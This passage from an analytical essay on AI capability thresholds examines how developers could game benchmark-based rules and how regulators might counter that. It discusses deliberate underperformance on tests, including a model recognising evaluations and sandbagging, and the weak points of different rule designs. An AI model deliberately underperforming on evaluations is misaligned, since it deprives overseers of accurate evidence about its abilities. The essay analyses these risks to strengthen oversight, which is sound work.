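| Any one of the screen's minimum scores is enough | Just over 14 points on MMLU-Pro, 26 on GPQA-diamond and 50 in mathematics |

A conjunctive rule is the easiest to game, because one deliberate failure keeps a model below the threshold and the developer can choose where to fail. Meta's first framework had this weakness, since it required every enabling capability. A disjunctive rule is the hardest to game, because the developer has to hide every strength that exceeds a cut-off. Separate domain thresholds share this advantage, but the rule within a domain may be easier to game. If a domain's threshold requires passing three of four tests, a developer has to fail only two to stay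 below it.

A developer can bias a comparison with a reference model without changing the new model. It could choose tests so easy that both models get nearly full marks, put more effort into prompting the reference model, or wait until it has seen the scores to decide how large a difference is "negligible", since the EU's Code gives no figure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends using the same prompting methods for both models and comparing them at similar stages of development. It also warns that a model may gain a new ability, such as operating a computer, while appearing weaker on the usual benchmarks.

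Case-by-case judgement gives a developer no exact number to aim for, and an experienced assessor might ask why a model that is good at everything else does badly in one science. But a developer that supplies most of the evidence can leave out the most damaging results.

### Underperformance that no developer intended

A model can also score below its real ability without its developer intending it. The set-up failure that lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores in 2025 was an accident. In 2026, refusals lowered GPT-6 Astra's scores on OpenAI's biology tests, and whether it passed the test of tacit laboratory knowledge depended on how OpenAI counted the refusals.

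More worryingly, a model might recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should rule out this and other explanations before accepting a low score. Anthropic's August Risk Report left open the possibility that models recognise tests more often than developers believe. If they do, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a high score is as convincing as before.

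This kind of error would probably affect many tests at once. A disjunctive rule still gives the best protection because the model has to hide its ability on every test, but if it does so consistently, running ten tests is little better than running one.

### What the countermeasures achieve

The first defence Hobbhahn and colleagues propose is reputation, since customers may avoid a model with low scores. That would discourage a company from sabotaging all its results, but few customers would leave over a 3.5-point drop on one science test. A company might also advertise high scores while reporting lower ones to the regulator, though anyone could compare the two.

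They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and they rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch offenders. A regulator could keep a second set of questions secret and compare scores on the two sets. This works well for detecting large differences, but reliably detecting a drop of 3.5 points would take more than 3,000 questions of equal difficulty in each set, and questions that take an expert half an hour are expensive to write.

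Detailed instructions leave less room for manipulation. For most question-and-answer benchmarks, the proposal specifies how to prompt the model and requires the average of three full runs, so a developer can't report only the worst one. Longer tasks, in which a model works with tools, are easier to manipulate because the result depends on the software around the model. The proposal therefore requires that software to include at least some basic tools, such as those for running commands and editing code.

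Finally, the regulator could repeat the tests and replace the developer's result with its own if it got "substantially better performance" with the same methods. This is probably the strongest defence, but Qwen2.5-72B's 3.5 points might not count as substantial. A margin below the cut-off would also help. If every model within 0.2 of the cut-off were examined more closely, Qwen2.5-72B would have to lose nearly 10 points on GPQA-diamond to avoid this. That loss would also take it below the screen's 40% minimum for that test, so the screen would need the same kind of margin.

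### Paying for fewer errors

Cheaper tests have larger errors. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering. For a model that solves half the tasks, this raises the standard error from about 2 percentage points to 7. They propose a limit of $1,000 or three days of staff time per benchmark, so all six would require at most $6,000 or 18 days, which is little for a company that trains leading models.

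Later stages of testing take more resources. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with benchmark comparisons, moves on to tests of the skills whose absence holds attackers back, and ends with simulations of much of an attack. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies take longer than automated tests but give stronger evidence about real risk. A general score or a reference model can therefore take little effort to apply, while a threshold on combinations may need the simulations. Case-by-case judgement takes the most work if assessors gather all of this evidence for every model.

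False alarms also raise the cost of assessment. Suppose a full investigation costs 50 times as much as a ten-test screen. If exceeding the threshold on any one test triggers an investigation, and 40% of harmless models do so by chance, the average cost per harmless model is 21 times that of the screen alone. Assessors could first repeat any test on which a model exceeded the threshold, using new questions. If errors are independent, this cuts false alarms from 40% to about 2.5% and adds an average of only half a test per harmless model. A model that truly exceeds one threshold is still caught about 81% of the time, down from at least 90%.

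Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Yocarini's *Stellingen behorende bij het proefschrift Testing in Higher Education*, the propositions that accompany the thesis, treats the debate over compensation as mainly about weighing these two errors. If a miss is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *m*). The threshold is 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

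A disjunctive rule suits a first screen, as in METR's template, and safeguards that place little burden on users. An average is useful for tracking general progress, but not for ruling out a model that excels at only one skill. A conjunctive rule suits the most burdensome measures, such as halting development, if attackers can't supply any of the skills themselves. Even then, the regulator should set the cut-offs low enough to allow for measurement error and run the tests itself, because deliberately failing one test would be enough to avoid the measures.
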